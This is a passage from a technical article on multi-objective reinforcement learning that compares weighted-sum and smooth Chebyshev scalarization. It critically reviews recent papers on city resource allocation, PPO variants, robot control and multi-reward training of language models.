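With $p = 0$ this is (0, 2), and with $p = 1$ it is (3, 0). With $p = 1/2$ it is (0.875, 1.25), whereas the point with 0.875 rides in A on the straight line between the extremes has 1.42 rides in B. Every $p$ strictly between 0 and 1 gives a point below the line, because the taxi sometimes gives two rides in A and then wastes the last slot driving to B. The set of reachable values is therefore not convex, and no weighted sum selects any of these intermediate policies. If the network also received the time as input, the taxi could randomize in the first slot only, which would solve the problem.

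Networks that control robots have a similar limit. For a continuous action such as a steering angle, the network usually outputs the centre and width of a single bell curve. It can steer left or right of an obstacle, but it can't choose randomly between the two without often steering straight ahead. Researchers may also switch off the randomness when they test a trained network. In both cases the Pareto front can curve inward, and a nonlinear rule may reach outcomes that weighted sums miss.

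### A smoother Chebyshev rule

The Chebyshev score is hard to optimize by gradients because it depends on the worst objective alone. Its gradient ignores all the others and, like that of the minimum, jumps when a different objective becomes the worst. In 2024, Xi Lin and colleagues proposed a smooth version for gradient-based optimization:

$$C_\mu(\mathbf{v}) = \mu \log \sum_i \exp\!\Big(\frac{w_i\,(z_i - v_i)}{\mu}\Big)$$

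Lower is better, as before. When $\mu$ is small, the score is close to the largest weighted shortfall. When $\mu$ is large, the rule ranks outcomes almost as a weighted sum does. For the taxi's three best plans, with the ideal point (3, 2) and the weights 1/3 and 2/3, the scores are:

| $\mu$ | (3, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 2) | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.33 | 0.74 | 1.00 | (1, 1) |
| 1 | 1.57 | 1.36 | 1.31 | (0, 2) |

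At $\mu = 1$, the rule selects (0, 2), as a weighted sum with the same weights would. Too much smoothing therefore removes the Chebyshev rule's advantage over a weighted sum.

### Allocating a city's resources

*GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 19 test problems set in an imaginary city with limited stocks of resources such as water and labour. At each step the agent adds or removes one unit of production for one demand, such as a food bank, or changes nothing. The designer of a problem chooses how the objectives depend on production, and so can create fronts with dents or gaps.

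Their own agent learns by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how far each update changes the policy. They experimented with several scalarization functions and report that smooth Chebyshev was the most robust on highly non-convex fronts, but they give no figures for that comparison. Their published figures compare whole algorithms. The table shows hypervolume as a share of the best possible, averaged over five training runs:

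| Problem | PPO with smooth Chebyshev | Pareto Set Learning | PD-MORL | Envelope Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: smooth, convex front | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.973 | 0.889 |
| 1b: oscillating objectives | 0.696 | 0.887 | 0.439 | 0.459 |
| 1c: non-convex, sparse rewards | 0.282 | 0.211 | 0.136 | 0.065 |
| 3b: the same with five objectives | 0.295 | 0.197 | 0.013 | 0.112 |

The agent with smooth Chebyshev scalarization performed best on the two problems that Jiang and colleagues identify as non-convex. However, its results on problem 1c had a standard deviation of 0.21, three times its lead over Pareto Set Learning. Across all 16 problems compared, Pareto Set Learning did best on 10. The four algorithms also differ in much more than their scalarization, so the table can't isolate the effect of the scalarization function.

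The agent rescales every objective by the best value found so far, then applies smooth Chebyshev to each step's reward. Scoring single steps can reward balance here because each step's reward describes the city's entire current production. If that production is worth (3, 2), the agent receives the score of (3, 2) at every step for as long as it keeps the allocation. In the taxi problem, scoring single steps was useless because each step's reward recorded at most one new ride.

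Jiang and colleagues then evaluate the allocation the agent reaches at the end of a deterministic run. Because the run is deterministic, randomization can't fill in the concave regions of the Pareto front, and the Chebyshev rule's guarantee for choices among fixed outcomes applies. This is a reasonable test of that guarantee, but it tests neither SER nor ESR, which would both apply the scalarization function to the sum of the reward vectors.

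### Nonlinear losses in PPO

In *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) tried four ways of using nonlinear scalarization in PPO and found all of them unstable.

Their explanation concerns the way PPO limits its updates. After collecting some runs, PPO estimates the advantage $A$ of each action taken, meaning how much better it was than the policy's average from that state. Let $\rho$ be the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO maximizes the average of

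$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 0.8,\, 1.2)\,A\big)$$

where clip replaces any ratio below 0.8 by 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 by 1.2. For an action with a positive advantage, this expression stops growing once the action's probability has risen by 20%, so the update gains nothing by raising it further. With several objectives, each has its own advantages and its own clipped average $L_i$. The four variants were:

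- a smooth maximum, $\frac{1}{\tau}\log\sum_i \exp(\tau w_i L_i)$, in place of the weighted sum $\sum_i w_i L_i$
- weights inspired by Nash welfare, proportional to $1/(V_i(s) - n_i + \delta)$, where $V_i(s)$ is the predicted future return from the current state, $n_i$ a poor reference value and $\delta$ a small constant
- an addition to every advantage, equal to the gap between the predicted return and that of a good policy found earlier
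- a mixed version that applies the nonlinear function only where clipping is inactive

According to Ambadkar and colleagues, these functions change the effective size of an update from one batch of data to the next, while the clipping range was set for fixed weights. Updates are then too large in some directions and too small in others. The Nash weights also magnify errors, so if the true margin $V_i(s) - n_i$ is 0.2 and the network predicts 0.1, the weight roughly doubles. The explanation is plausible, but Ambadkar and colleagues report no scores for the four variants, so readers can't judge how severe the instability was.

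The variants also score the $L_i$, which measure improvement over the previous policy, rather than the returns. At the start of an update $\rho$ is 1, so if the advantages are normalized to average zero, every $L_i$ is zero, whether the current policy's returns are (3, 0) or (1, 1). A function of these values therefore can't rank a balanced policy above a lopsided one.

The Nash weights use predicted returns, but only those still to come. For example, suppose a taxi with four slots has given a ride in A and driven to B, leaving two slots. If it stays in B, it expects a further return of (0, 2). With $n_i = 0$ and $\delta = 0.01$, a ride in A then has a weight of 100 and a ride in B a weight of about 0.5. These weights favour driving back to A, for a total of (2, 0), over staying in B, for a total of (1, 2).

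Under SER, the weights would be the slopes at the average return of the whole run, and the same weights would apply in every state. Ambadkar and colleagues tried a single global estimate in place of the state-by-state predictions. This stabilized the weights but removed the adaptivity they wanted, so they rejected it. Their experience is a reason to avoid putting nonlinear functions inside PPO's loss, but it is little evidence about whether PPO can optimize SER or ESR. The city-planning agent also uses PPO, but it applies its function to the rewards before PPO computes advantages, so PPO has an ordinary single-reward problem to optimize.

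The method that Ambadkar and colleagues recommend, D³PO, uses a weighted sum. They compared three ways to implement one on simulated robots, with five training runs of 1.5 million steps each. The table gives the hypervolume in units of 100,000:

| Robot and objectives | Combine advantages, then clip | Normalize each advantage, combine, then clip | Clip each objective, then combine |
|---|---|---|---|
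| Humanoid: speed, low energy use | 1.50 | 2.67 | 3.76 |
| Hopper: speed, jump height | 1.23 | 1.25 | 1.30 |
| Ant: speed in two directions | 1.53 | 1.60 | 1.91 |

Suppose an action has advantages of 1 and −0.9 on two equally weighted objectives. If PPO combines the advantages before clipping, the result is 0.05, and the gradient is zero once the action's probability has risen by more than 20%. If PPO clips each objective separately, the first objective's gradient is also zero at that point, but the second's still pushes the probability back down.

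On the humanoid, changing only the order of operations raised the hypervolume by a factor of 2.5. Comparisons between scalarization functions are therefore hard to interpret if the rest of the algorithm changes too.

### Scoring the steps of a simulated runner

Chen, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, kept the algorithm the same and changed the scalarization function. They used the HalfCheetah task, in which a simulated two-legged runner should move fast and use little energy.

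Their method trains a network to act well under any scalar reward function $R(s,a)$. It estimates the value of an action as $\mathbf{F}(s,a,\mathbf{z}) \cdot \mathbf{z}$, where the vector $\mathbf{z}$ summarizes the reward function:

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{B}(s,a)\,R(s,a)\big]$$

$\mathbf{F}$ and $\mathbf{B}$ are learned networks, and the average is over recorded experience. After training, a user can specify a new reward function, compute its $\mathbf{z}$ and immediately get a policy. Since $R$ depends only on the current state and action, a nonlinear function of the objectives has to be applied to each step's rewards, unless the designer adds the accumulated reward to the state.

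| Training rule | Utility (thousands) | Hypervolume (hundred millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 7.69 | 1.24 |
| Smooth Chebyshev, $\mu = 0.1$ | 6.33 | 1.00 |

Chen and colleagues describe the second row as comparably strong, though its utility is 18% lower and its hypervolume 19% lower. Utility here is the average weighted sum over randomly drawn weights, so by definition it favours training on weighted sums, but hypervolume does not have this built-in bias.

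One possible reason is that step-level Chebyshev penalizes the runner for every slow step, even if the rest of the run makes up for it. Another lies in the formula, which Chen and colleagues print as

$$f(\mathbf{r}) = \mu \log \sum_i \exp\!\Big(\frac{w_i\,(r_i - z_i)}{\mu}\Big)$$

with the reference point (2, 0) for $\mathbf{z}$. The agent maximizes this number, but two minus signs are missing, so the formula gives roughly the largest weighted surplus instead of penalizing the largest shortfall. Compare step rewards of (4, −4) and (3, −1) with equal weights of 1/2. The weighted surpluses are (1, −2) and (0.5, −0.5), so the printed formula scores the first at about 1 and the second at about 0.5. The true Chebyshev rule prefers the second, whose largest shortfall is 0.5 instead of 2.

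If the code matches the printed formula, the agent learned to favour whichever objective was already doing best. In that case, the lower scores would not be evidence against the Chebyshev rule.

### An adaptive rule for real robots

Murillo-González, Ali and Liu, in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, report the largest gain for a method based on smooth Chebyshev. In their main task, a wheeled robot has to find scattered objects and explore an arena while spending little time exposed, as it might have to when monitoring animals in a fragile habitat. They trained the method in simulation with eight sets of weights and five random seeds, then tested it on a real robot.

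| Method | Hypervolume |
|---|---|
| PASTA, their adaptive method | 0.291 |
| Weighted sum | 0.199 |
| Smooth Chebyshev, $\mu = 10$ | 0.200 |
| Smooth Chebyshev, $\mu = 1$ | 0.187 |
| Smooth Chebyshev, $\mu = 0.1$ | 0.140 |
| Ordinary Chebyshev | 0.122 |

PASTA begins training with a large $\mu$ and gradually reduces it, which makes the function more like the ordinary Chebyshev rule. It raises $\mu$ again when more than 40% of the pairs of objectives it checks have conflicting gradients, meaning that a step improving one objective makes the other worse. Ambadkar and colleagues found such conflicts in 36% to 53% of training steps on their simulated robots.

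PASTA also removes from each objective's gradient any part that opposes another objective's gradient. Suppose the gradients of two objectives are (1, 0) and (−1, 1). Their sum, (0, 1), doesn't improve the first objective. Removing the opposing parts leaves (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), whose sum, (0.5, 1.5), improves both objectives.

Murillo-González and colleagues removed or fixed parts of PASTA to see which ones mattered:

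| Version | Hypervolume |
|---|---|
| Full PASTA | 0.291 |
| Without gradient projection | 0.187 |
| Without the conflict signal for $\mu$ | 0.295 |
| $\mu$ fixed at 0.01 | 0.276 |
| $\mu$ fixed at 5 | 0.290 |
| $\mu$ fixed at 10 | 0.262 |

Without projection, PASTA does slightly worse than the weighted sum. With projection, PASTA easily beats the weighted sum at every fixed $\mu$ tested, and adapting $\mu$ to conflicts does not improve the average. The weighted-sum baseline is standard PPO without projection, so PASTA's gain over it probably comes mostly from the projection.

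The published update rule supports this reading. PASTA applies the smooth Chebyshev formula to normalized run returns, but uses the result only to train the critic, which is the network that predicts future returns. The formula's slopes determine how much the critic's error on each objective counts in that training. The policy update adds the projected gradients without weighting them, so the user's weights would have no effect on the policy if the critic's predictions were perfect. PASTA therefore optimizes neither SER nor ESR for the Chebyshev function, even though it computes that function from returns.

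The performance measure may also favour a method that largely ignores the weights. Murillo-González and colleagues compare hypervolumes separately for each set of weights. If each measurement covers a single outcome, its hypervolume is the product of the outcome's margins over the reference point on each objective. A balanced policy then scores well even when the user weights the objectives unequally.

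PASTA also achieved higher hypervolume overall on four simulated robots and two tasks with small drones. In one drone task, a drone crosses the lanes of two others, and in the other, three drones fly in a triangle around a moving obstacle.

The baselines allow a cleaner comparison of scalarization functions because they share one PPO architecture. Among them, hypervolume fell steadily as the function came closer to the ordinary Chebyshev rule, though the standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.08 are large. This is consistent with the theorem that the Chebyshev rule can select every point on the front, because the theorem describes the best policy under the rule, which a network may fail to find if most objectives contribute almost nothing to its gradient. For these robots, the difficulty of training seems to have outweighed any benefit from reaching dents in the front.

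### Language models with several reward scores

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the text so far, and its action is the next piece of text. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to a prompt, a program or another model scores each response, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers of an assistant may use one score for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and combine them in a sum with fixed weights.

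If a response is scored only when it is complete, its return is its score vector. Applying a nonlinear function to each response's scores is then ESR, and applying it to the average scores over many responses is SER. As in the choice between two treatments, ESR fits helpfulness and harmlessness better, because a model that mixes helpful but harmful answers with harmless but useless refusals can have balanced average scores even though none of its answers is both helpful and harmless.

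Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, studied weights that change during training. They trained the openly available language model Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems from the Math500 collection. Each response is scored 0 or 1 on correctness, brevity and clarity of reasoning. Their baselines use fixed weights that emphasize accuracy (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), treat the scores equally, or emphasize brevity and clarity (0.25, 0.375, 0.375).

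Even with the weights that emphasize accuracy, a correct response that is long and unclear scores 0.5, the same as a wrong one that is short and clear. Under the product or the minimum, a response would score 1 if it met all three criteria and 0 otherwise. The average of either score over responses would be the fraction that meet all three.

Lu and colleagues keep the weighted sum. Their first method multiplies it by a factor that depends on the model's recent progress:

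$$0.5 + 1.5\tanh(\Delta)$$

$\Delta$ is how much the latest version of the model increases the hypervolume of the results so far on a validation set. The factor is 0.5 when $\Delta$ is zero and approaches 2 as $\Delta$ grows. It mainly changes the size of the update. Because it is the same for all responses in a training step, it never changes which response scores higher or how the objectives trade off.

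They tested the method with three learning algorithms and three sets of weights. In four of the nine combinations it did better than the baseline on accuracy, length and clarity, and in the other five the results were mixed. With the weights that emphasize accuracy, the averages over each run's non-dominated versions were:

| Algorithm | Weighting | Accuracy | Length in tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
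| GRPO | Fixed | 0.832 | 701 | 0.962 |
| GRPO | Hypervolume-guided | 0.850 | 619 | 0.970 |
| REINFORCE | Fixed | 0.789 | 837 | 0.977 |
| REINFORCE | Hypervolume-guided | 0.805 | 827 | 0.988 |
| RLOO | Fixed | 0.827 | 677 | 0.965 |
| RLOO | Hypervolume-guided | 0.829 | 813 | 0.940 |

Some or all of the reported gains may be noise. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) compares each response with others to the same prompt, and its standard form divides the differences by the standard deviation of the scores, which cancels any factor common to all the scores. If Lu and colleagues used the standard form, their method could not have affected training with GRPO, and the gain of 0.018 in accuracy would be chance variation between runs. The gain with REINFORCE is no larger, so it may also be chance variation.

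The second method changes the weights relative to each other and doesn't need a user's preferences. It computes how much training on each objective contributes to overall improvement and shifts weight towards the objectives that contribute most. In training with GRPO on Math500, it produced fronts that dominated those of all three fixed weightings.

Lu and colleagues argue that fixed weights fail because the objectives are non-convex functions of the network's parameters. But returns can be non-convex in the parameters without the front having concave regions. If the taxi chooses between its two extreme plans with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, both returns are non-convex functions of the parameter $\theta$, yet the front is still the straight line from (3, 0) to (0, 2). Showing that a language model's front has concave regions would require evidence about the scores the model can reach.

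They also give a more practical reason for changing the weights during training. Some objectives are easier to learn and stop improving early, but with fixed weights, training effort still goes to them. Shifting weight to the other objectives can speed up training, whatever the shape of the Pareto front.

Changing the weights in this way differs from using a nonlinear scalarization function. The temporary weights under SER also change during training, but they follow from a function the designer chose. Lu and colleagues' weights depend on how fast each objective is improving, so two models with the same average scores could receive different weights. The designer also has not specified which trade-off the training should end with.
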